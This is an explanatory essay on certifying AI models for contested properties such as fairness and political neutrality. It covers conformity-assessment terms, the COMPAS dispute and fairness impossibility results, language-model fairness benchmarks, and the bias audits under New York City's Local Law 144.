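# Certifying AI models for fairness, neutrality and honesty when auditors and vendors disagree on definitions

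## What does a certificate claim, and where can its definition be disputed?

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets written requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the examples of radio transmitters, which must be certified under American rules, and the Energy Star label for energy-efficient products, which also relies on certification. Lawmakers and buyers now want similar assurance about AI models, the systems behind chatbots, hiring tools and medical software. Some of the properties they ask about, including fairness, political neutrality and honesty, are harder to specify than radio interference because they are contested properties, meaning that informed people define them in incompatible ways. An outside tester and the company that built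 a model can both test it carefully and reach opposite verdicts because they define the property differently.

### Who audits, who attests and who accredits

Two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, maintain the vocabulary of certification, which developed around ordinary manufactured goods. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. In an attestation, which follows the audit, somebody decides from the audit's findings that the product meets the requirements and issues a statement saying so.

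The name of the statement depends on who signs it. A vendor, the company that develops or sells the model, can attest to its own product, which the standard calls a declaration. If the signer is independent of the vendor and has no stake as a user of the product, the statement is a certification and the signer is the certifier. Hiring an outside consultant does not turn a declaration into a certification, because the work counts as the vendor's own as long as the vendor controls the consultant.

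Vendors also run internal audits, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders rarely see the results and tend not to regard the audits as independent. The auditor who matters for certification works outside the vendor and tests the model or checks the vendor's evidence. Sometimes the certifier is also the auditor.

An accreditation body examines the auditors and certifiers themselves and attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent. In a comparable arrangement for AI, European Union member states designate "notified bodies", independent organizations that assess certain high-risk systems, such as facial recognition, against the EU's AI Act.

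The people who test and certify a product don't vouch for the requirements themselves. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the electrical cord but not the heating element. A pot could pass an accredited laboratory's tests against that standard, receive a certificate from an honest certifier, and still start a fire. The word "certified" may also refer to something other than the product. According to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), a note by a now defunct international association for accreditation, people most often associate certification with ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, which concern how an organization manages quality and its effect on the environment. A company can hold such a certificate without anyone having tested what it sells.

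ISO/IEC's standard adds that somebody has to define the requirements before the audit starts, or the auditor won't know what information to collect. But it counts any "need or expectation that is stated" as a requirement, whether in detail or in general terms. "The chatbot shall be politically neutral" therefore qualifies, even though it is almost no help to the person who has to test it.

### From a concept to a verdict

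Somebody has to make several decisions to get from that sentence to a certificate. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences that has four levels, from top to bottom: the background concept (the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word), the systematized concept (one meaning, spelled out), the measuring instrument and the individual measurements. They observe that machine-learning researchers seem to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. A certificate also needs a threshold and a verdict.

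In the claim "this chatbot is politically neutral", the word "neutral" could mean that the chatbot declines to take sides, that it gives people on opposing sides equally good help (even-handedness), or that it follows the evidence on each question, even when the evidence favors one party. An auditor and a vendor can in good faith choose different definitions, and researchers have built tests based on more than one of them.

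Suppose the auditor and vendor agree to certify even-handedness. They still need an operational definition, which restates the property as a procedure that yields a score or a verdict. They might ask the chatbot for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, then for one against it, and compare the two. They could disagree about what makes two requests match. The best-known arguments for and against a policy rarely have the same structure, and a pair of requests with identical wording may put one side's case in terms that nobody on that side would use. They could also disagree about whether a chatbot that refuses both requests is even-handed or merely useless.

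The vendor and auditor can also disagree about which test items to use. Items drawn mainly from American disputes about guns and abortion reveal little about how the chatbot handles Indian or Brazilian politics. The vendor may want items that resemble what its customers type, while the auditor may prefer rare and heated questions because it expects problems there.

Then somebody must score the replies. Human raters have political leanings, and the cheaper option, a language model that scores another model's answers, may have them too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on such model graders, repeats a standard distinction between random and systematic error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many items, but a grader that consistently prefers one side's vocabulary will be wrong in the same direction however many items it scores.

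The threshold turns the score into a pass or a fail, and the verdict applies that result to a particular system. The parties may also disagree about which system that is, because vendors update chatbots often and the customer may be using a version that the auditor never saw. ISO/IEC's vocabulary covers this with two terms, "scope of attestation", which means what the certificate covers, and "surveillance", which means repeated checks to keep it valid.

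A hypothetical example shows how these disagreements differ in kind. The auditor and the vendor run 500 matched pairs, accept each other's scoring, and agree on a limit of 5%. The chatbot treats both sides equally well in 460 pairs, treats the left better in 28, and treats the right better in 12. The vendor subtracts 12 from 28, gets a net lean of 16 pairs in 500, or 3.2%, and announces a pass. The auditor counts all 40 unequal pairs, or 8%, and announces a fail.

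Neither the vendor nor the auditor has made a mistake. The vendor defines neutrality as having no overall lean, while the auditor defines it as treating both users in each pair alike. More testing will not end their dispute, because they disagree about the concept, not the arithmetic. With 500 pairs, the vendor's figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the true lean could be above the 5% limit. Running 2,000 pairs would halve that margin and, if the proportions held, put the vendor safely under the limit by its own measure, but the auditor's figure would still be about 8%.

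Testing can resolve disputes about measurement. If the auditor suspects that the grader favours one side, human raters from both sides can score a sample of the replies it graded without seeing its scores, and everyone can then compare the two sets of scores.

Disputes about how much is enough are a little less clear-cut. With a limit of 10%, the chatbot would have passed by either count. Experiments could help to choose between 5% and 10% by showing how large a gap users notice, or how large a gap shifts their opinions. Those results settle the dispute if the parties agree on what the limit should prevent, but if they don't, they are arguing about the concept again.

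### Gallie's championship

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some words have no right definition for the parties to look up. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) starts from two remarks about a picture, that it is painted in oils and that it is a work of art. Someone who denies the first thinks the painter used something else, perhaps tempera, and both sides understand what they disagree about. Someone who denies the second may accept every physical fact about the picture, because the dispute is over how to use the phrase "work of art".

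His main example is an imaginary sports championship. Teams play a game something like skittles, with no points and no official judges, and the champion is whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for height or spin. Each has loyal supporters who call it the true champion and can point to real merits in its play. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team has to give some weight to the qualities its rivals prize. But measuring speed more accurately would not win over any supporter of the team that bowls for direction.

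Gallie defines an essentially contested concept by five conditions. The concept must praise an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts in different orders. Changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as success in ways nobody can foresee. Each side must know that others contest its usage and have some grasp of their criteria. Gallie adds two conditions to distinguish such concepts from merely confused ones. All sides must look back to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to carry on what the exemplar achieved.

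Democracy is one of Gallie's real cases. Some people take it to mean above all that a majority can choose and remove the government. Others take it to mean that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching office, or that citizens take a continuous part in political life. All three views can claim descent from the same long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie considers disputes like this "perfectly genuine". No argument will resolve them, but respectable arguments and evidence sustain them.

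Political neutrality seems to meet the five defining conditions, but it less clearly meets the other two. It isn't obvious what the shared exemplar would be (perhaps the impartial judge or the career civil servant), and without one, "neutral" may be a confusing label for several separate properties. That would be better for a certifier, who could drop the label and test each property under its own name. Security certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme, has long worked without a single definition of "secure".

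*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) fully accepts Gallie's diagnosis for fairness. One of its examples is the debate between individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, and group fairness, which requires it to treat different groups, such as men and women, similarly. Computer scientists usually conduct this debate in mathematics. Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is really about values, specifically how much each individual's experience should matter, and that the mathematics makes it inaccessible to the people the system will affect. Choosing individual fairness doesn't settle the dispute, because people also disagree about what makes two individuals similar.

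### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Even when everyone agrees on the concept, a test can fail to measure it. Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that American health providers use to pick patients with complex health problems for programmes that offer extra resources. The programmes were clearly meant for those with the greatest need for care, but need is hard to observe, so many of the models predicted the cost of care instead.

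Cost, however, depends on access to care as well as on health. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach draw on, examined one such model and found that Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health. A model could therefore predict costs accurately and still not do what its users thought it did. Better evidence could settle the question in this case because the parties already shared a concept to check the numbers against.

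Jacobs and Wallach break construct validity into seven aspects, and the cost model does badly on several. Content validity requires a measure to capture the whole property and nothing else, but cost also reflects access to care. Discriminant validity requires that the scores not track anything they shouldn't, and the racial pattern was a warning that they did. Predictive validity depends on whether the scores fit related facts that the model did not use, in this case the patients' actual health. Consequential validity concerns what happens to people once somebody acts on the scores. The remaining three are face validity (whether the results look plausible), hypothesis validity (whether they support what researchers already believe about the property) and convergent validity (whether they agree with established measures).

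Convergent validity, or agreement between measures of the same thing, can mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. COMPAS scores would probably agree well with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and the agreement would hide the flaw they share. Agreement between two neutrality tests that use the same questions could hide a shared flaw in the same way.

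A measure first has to be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. They also stress that validity is always a matter of degree, which fits awkwardly with certification because a product either gets a certificate or doesn't.

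### How practitioners and auditors define their terms

These difficulties matter more because the people who build and audit AI have not settled on working definitions. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Twelve described fairness in terms of good, balanced data and the results it leads to, ten in terms of how the model behaves, and four as a matter of ethical practice, with some overlap between the groups. An auditor would examine the training data under the first definition, the model's outputs under the second, and the company's procedures under the third.

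Individual answers differed even more. One practitioner tested a chatbot by asking it the same question as a Christian and as a Muslim, and called it fair if the results were equal. Another, discussing a Covid-19 dataset, said a model is fair if its accuracy exceeds 80%. A model could easily pass the second test and fail the first. Boufaied and colleagues treat the accuracy answer as a misunderstanding, which seems right, but a vendor's engineer could sincerely believe it and write it into a specification. A third practitioner called fairness an ethical term and said, "I don't have a quantification for it."

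The researchers recruited a small group of volunteers, mainly through LinkedIn, so the proportions mean little. The interviewers also explained fairness to participants who did not know the term, which probably made the answers more alike.

Definitions also vary in research on auditing. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, August 2026) reviews 58 documents, selected from 4,259, on audits that extend beyond the model to how its parts, its users and other systems work together. Fewer than 5% of the 58, so two at most, refer to an established standard or certification. Together, the documents set out to assess 33 different qualities, about seven each. "Lack of bias" (45% of the documents), "fairness" (31%) and "non-discrimination" (26%) appear as separate entries. Fewer than half of the documents use the word "auditor", and those that do differ on whether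 the auditor works inside or outside the organization.

The review covers only part of the field, and its searches date from November 2024. About two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one, and the reviewers left out ISO's standards, so commercial auditors may well be more orderly than the review suggests. Still, ISO/IEC's definition of an audit depends on requirements set in advance, and little of the reviewed literature supplies them. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of what they read resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

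## Can one system satisfy every definition of fairness?

Setting requirements in advance does not always prevent a dispute, because two precise and reasonable requirements may be impossible to meet together. The best-known example is the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. A newsroom, acting as auditor, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the vendor, denied this. They used different measures of fairness, and both calculated their results correctly.

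### ProPublica's audit and Northpointe's reply

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, when the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases suggested that wrong matches affected about 4% of the records. To compare errors by race, ProPublica used the 7,214 people whose records covered at least two years, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

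COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted both as higher risk because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. ProPublica also followed the guide in treating a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so the auditor and the vendor agreed on what COMPAS was meant to predict.

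| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later reoffended, then compared COMPAS's errors by race. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (the false positive rate). Among those who did, it had given a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants (the false negative rate).

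*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts that Northpointe argued for predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend, to be the same in each group. The newsroom's own table puts that share at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a judge can read a higher-risk score in almost the same way whatever the defendant's race.

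Northpointe's 37-page critique also objected to counting medium scores as high risk. ProPublica answered that the disparity grew when it counted only high scores, with Black defendants who did not reoffend three times as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high risk. It answered the charge that it had ignored base rates by saying that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score even after adjusting for later reoffending, criminal history, age and gender.

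ProPublica also wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. ProPublica drew its conclusion from a different measure. COMPAS flagged white reoffenders 2.23 times as often as white defendants who did not reoffend, while the ratio for Black defendants was 1.61. This ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, and Black defendants started from a higher base rate.

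*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important error in the two-year datasets, so the percentages are better treated as the figures the two sides argued over than as exact facts about Broward County. Correcting them would not end the argument, because it arises from the arithmetic of the fairness definitions.

### Why equal predictive values produce unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that the false positive rate (FPR), the false negative rate (FNR), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the base rate (p) are tied together. Take a group of n people. The tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × n of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all its flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p) × n people who do not reoffend gives the false positive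 rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the second and third factors are the same for both. Only p/(1 − p) differs, and it is larger in the group with the higher base rate.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 25%. In the first group, 500 people will reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Since 70% of its flags are right, it must flag 500 people altogether, 150 of them wrongly. That is 30% of the 500 people who will not reoffend. In the second group, 250 people will reoffend. The tool flags 175 of them and 250 people altogether, so it wrongly flags 75 of the 750 who will not reoffend, or 10%. Northpointe would have passed this tool, while ProPublica would have reported that it was three times as likely to flag non-reoffenders in the first group as in the second.

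The vendor could lower the first group's false positive rate to 10%, but only by changing the tool's PPV or the share of reoffenders it catches in that group. If the tool still caught 70% of the reoffenders, its PPV would have to rise to 87.5%. That would require a better predictor, and the two groups' PPVs would no longer be equal. If the PPV stayed at 70%, the tool could flag only about 167 people in the first group, and it would miss 77% of the reoffenders instead of 30%.

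By the same formula, base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants if predictive values and false negative rates were equal. The actual ratio was 1.9, largely because COMPAS missed a much larger share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders. Northpointe could therefore fairly say that predictive parity made some of the disparity unavoidable, but not all of it.

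### The theorem for risk scores

Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. For these tools, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three fairness conditions. The first is calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% should turn out to reoffend. The other two, called balance conditions, require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend do too.

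They proved that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The result applies to any method of assigning scores, including a judge's intuition.

A few lines of algebra show why. Suppose reoffenders have an average score of x and everyone else an average of y, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. Unless both sides are zero, a higher p makes the left side larger and the right side smaller, so the equation can't hold for two groups with different base rates. Both sides are zero only if x is 1 and y is 0, meaning that every reoffender gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets 0%.

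Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict crime, loan defaults or job performance perfectly. Equal base rates do make the three conditions compatible, but Kleinberg and colleagues' example is a tool that gives everybody the same score, which would be useless to a court.

A vendor might try to equalize base rates by adjusting the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an attempt by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% using data from audit studies.

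### What a certificate can still claim

If fairness means meeting all these conditions at once, nobody can honestly certify a useful but imperfect predictor as fair when base rates differ. A certifier can still certify a named metric. It could state, for example, that in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, with medium and high scores counted as higher risk, the positive predictive values of COMPAS for Black and white defendants were within 5 percentage points of each other. COMPAS meets that standard on ProPublica's figures, but the certifier would have to refuse a second certificate requiring false positive rates within 5 points. A buyer who reads both verdicts can see that they do not contradict each other. One document could also report several metrics, as long as it did not claim that all of them were equal across groups.

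The choice of metric depends partly on what happens to the people a tool flags. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of two groups then differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months for each flagged defendant, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A wrong flag there gives someone unneeded help, and the people with a grievance are those the tool missed. In hiring, the measure used under US law is often the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

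*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify fairness in general, even if a system meets every criterion and the base rates are equal. Each criterion in the paper's framework compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. A lender might confirm that men and women have the same average credit score, but the women's scores could still be more spread out. A test of spread would catch that but leave some other difference unexamined. As long as the two groups' data differ at all, they differ on some quantity that the checklist does not test.

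That idea of fairness is demanding because it counts every difference between the groups' data as a possible violation, including differences that nobody has reason to mind. Smola and Smola acknowledge that a checklist can cover a limited family of criteria completely. On the COMPAS data, meeting just two criteria chosen by their method left a difference too small to measure. Their theorem gives good reason to distrust the word "fair" on a certificate, but no reason to distrust a certificate that lists what the auditor checked.

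### Does fairness require these metrics at all?

The impossibility results would matter less if most of the metrics were not requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Hedden (2021) argues that most are not. He collects eleven statistical criteria from the literature and tries to show that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate ten of them at once.

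In his example, everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a random draw then sends each person to room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, each room of 20 people gets 10 heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B. The false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. The algorithm fails both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's. Of the eleven criteria,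 it meets only calibration within groups, because a label of 0.75 means the same thing in either room.

Error rates differ between the rooms because most of the coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B land heads about half the time. A group's error rate therefore depends on how hard its cases are as well as on how a tool treats the group. An auditor who finds a gap in error rates can't tell from the gap alone which of the two caused it.

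Hedden allows that failing one of the ten criteria may be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. He also says that race, unlike a randomly assigned room, affects both how people behave and what features they have. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not strictly necessary.

According to a critique of this argument, summarized at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the criteria are not necessary for every automated decision system, but the coin example does not apply to most systems in use today, and the criteria might be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. The COMPAS case gives this some support. COMPAS has no label showing a defendant's true chance of reoffending and relies on a questionnaire about things such as past arrests, employment and housing. If police arrest innocent people more often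 in one group, a score can be well calibrated to arrests and still misjudge who commits crimes. Hedden's example is a strong reason not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of bias, but it does not justify ignoring the gap.

Another objection applies to both Hedden and his critics. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people in practice, and that anyone assessing harms has to look at the organizations that use the system. For instance, if a county's judges ignore the scores, equal error rates don't protect anyone. A certificate for a metric covers only the tool, so the county's decisions would need a separate audit.

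### How close is close enough?

The theorems are about exact equality, which few certifiers would demand. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only in situations close to one of the two exceptions. As stated, this result does not establish how much room a practical tolerance would give.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) examines when a tool's false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values can all be within a small margin across groups. With a margin of 5 percentage points, there were many feasible combinations when base rates differed by 10 points, and in some cases by 20. More accurate tools had more feasible combinations, as did tools that selected fewer people.

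Suppose the tool in the earlier example, where the base rates are 50% and 25%, becomes more cautious. It now catches 30% of reoffenders in the first group with a PPV of 75%, and 35% in the second with a PPV of 70%. The false positive rates are then 10% and 5%. The groups differ by no more than 5 points on each metric, so a certifier that allows a 5-point margin could pass the tool on all three. But the tool now misses about two-thirds of reoffenders, up from 30%.

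Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and American census surveys. In 29 of the 32 combinations they tested of an outcome and a way of grouping people, they found at least one selection of people that met all three constraints. One failure was a German exam with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. A travel-time prediction task had a wider spread in base rates between racial groups, nearly 21 points, but selections of up to 55% of the people could still meet all three constraints. Its base rates were closer to 50%, which leaves more room to meet them.

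The search had access to the true outcomes when selecting people, which no working tool has. It shows that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model could find them from the information available beforehand. Their result is good evidence against a vendor's claim that the theorems excuse it from trying, but an auditor can't conclude from it that a particular vendor could have done better.

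Smola and Smola derive a minimum for how far a tool must fall short of a different combination, equal selection rates and equal error rates. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the tool's predictive signal (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate). For a tool about as informative as COMPAS, with base rates 12 points apart, this minimum is only 3 or 4 points, while the sum for COMPAS itself was about 45.

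Northpointe could still object to a tool with equal error rates and similar selection rates, because its predictive values could differ by race. For example, a hypothetical tool could catch 62% of reoffenders and wrongly flag 35% of everyone else in both groups. Its selection rates would be only about 3 points apart, and it would be nearly as informative as COMPAS. With the Broward County base rates, however, 65% of the Black defendants it flagged would reoffend, compared with 53% of the white defendants. That is a 12-point gap, compared with 4 points for COMPAS.

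### From risk scores to language models

A language model can do the same job as COMPAS if someone asks it for a yes or no about each person. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) is about making closed models, whose internals the vendor keeps private, meet group fairness criteria in this kind of use. Chouldechova's identity applies unchanged, since it depends only on counts of flags and outcomes.

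Most people use chatbots for other things, such as drafting an email or explaining a diagnosis, where there is no flag and often no outcome to check the answer against. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) points out that existing group metrics need numerical outputs and don't suit long written answers. It also notes that there is little agreement on how large a difference to tolerate.

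*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses, even on a single metric. A court tool serves one jurisdiction, so an auditor can test it on the people who live there, but a chatbot has no definite population. Different uses can also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want to keep an applicant's gender from the model, while a doctor may need the model to take sex and pregnancy into account. Certifying each part of a system also doesn't certify the whole, because two models that are each fair can be unfair when one feeds its output to the other.

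"Impossibility" is too strong a word for this argument. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop it mathematically and that new frameworks might get around the obstacles. They make a good case that testing every use is impracticable, but they do not prove that no model could pass. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, which amounts to certifying a named metric for a named use.

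A metric can become meaningless even on a simple multiple-choice test. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on questions that give too little information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 always gave that response, so there were no other answers from which to calculate a bias score. Across the models in the study, a measure of disparity between subgroups was close to zero, apparently a good result. A second measure, applied to one of the same datasets, had no finite value for any model except Llama 3, because favourable answers were too rare and too unevenly spread. A vendor could quote the first measure and an auditor the second, but neither would show much about how the models behave when they give an answer other than "unknown".

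Researchers also disagree about whether models should treat groups alike at all. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on identical treatment. They argue that this is often the wrong standard. For example, a synagogue may legally consider only Reform Jews for executive director, and a shop that bans headwear may forbid an employee's baseball cap but must accommodate a hijab. Half of their own 16,000 questions cover cases where a model should distinguish between groups, and half cover cases where it should not. They tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias could make the models worse at recognizing relevant differences.

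A model that always treated groups identically could get a perfect score on most of the older benchmarks and fail half of these questions. Unlike in the conflict over COMPAS, no theorem prevents a model from meeting both demands, such as ignoring religion in a loan application and considering it in the synagogue's search. People disagree instead about when to treat groups differently. Some of the questions have answers in law or official statistics. Others, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, depend on values that Wang and colleagues state openly and expect some users to reject.

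A model that scores low on such questions may still be able to recognize the differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule to apply. The paper split the task into two steps, with the model first identifying any relevant difference between the groups and then making a decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this did significantly better than asking for the decision in one step. An auditor who asks in one step and a vendor who asks in two could therefore report different scores for the same model, even if they agree on what fairness requires.

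## What happened when New York required bias audits?

A government can settle an argument over fairness metrics by writing one of them into law, as New York City did for hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. *Local Law 144* (City of New York, 2021) covers automated tools that screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice. Enforcement began in July 2023. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

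### The rule and its metric

Employers bear these duties, although most lease their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues point out that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) limits the law to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. Two companies can therefore use the same résumé screener and only one of them will need an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law covers it.

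To count as independent, an auditor must have had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool. During the audit, it can't be employed by the vendor or by an employer that wants to use the tool, or hold a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can choose the auditor and pay for the audit, and the rule doesn't require the auditor to be accredited.

The auditor then calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), the group with the highest selection rate, and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the second rate by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

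This metric avoids the argument over COMPAS because it doesn't use data on people's later outcomes. Without that data, it can't show whether a gap comes from a biased tool or from differences in the applicants' qualifications.

Employers must post the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data and the date they began using the tool. They post this on their own websites, and the city keeps no central collection.

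The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues describe the law as relying on disclosure to steer job seekers away from biased tools and lead employers to choose fairer ones, both to attract applicants and to avoid trouble with federal regulators. Other discrimination laws still apply, and federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal test of discrimination.

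### How the choice of data changes the result

DCWP lets several employers share one audit based on their combined data. An employer can rely on the shared audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Combining data can reverse the result, as in this hypothetical case of two employers using the same tool.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
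| Employer X | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.75, for B |
| Employer Y | 40 of 400 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70, for B |
| Both together | 100 of 500 (20%) | 187 of 500 (37.4%) | 0.53, for A |

Group B does worse at both employers, but the shared audit would show group A doing far worse. Most of group B applied to employer X, which selects many people, while most of group A applied to employer Y, which selects few. The pooled rates are correct, but they would mislead an applicant to either employer. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and a technical report on bias in AI by ISO/IEC (2021) lists it among the problems that data can cause. If the auditor gave the two employers equal weight, the average rates would be 35% for A and 26% for B, and B's ratio would be 0.74.

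In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, published in 44 reports. They often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some underlying results.

Missing data can matter as much as pooling. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the rule leaves those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the ratios could move if x people were missing and all of them belonged to one group:

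selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

DCWP's first example has 250 applicants with missing demographic data. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected every one, it would have selected 170 of 640 Black applicants, or 27%. If it advanced every one, it would have selected 420 of 640, or 66%. With the white selection rate unchanged, the published ratio of 0.84 could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27. Across the real audits that disclosed enough to do this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case for each group, which Gerchick and colleagues consider unlikely. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

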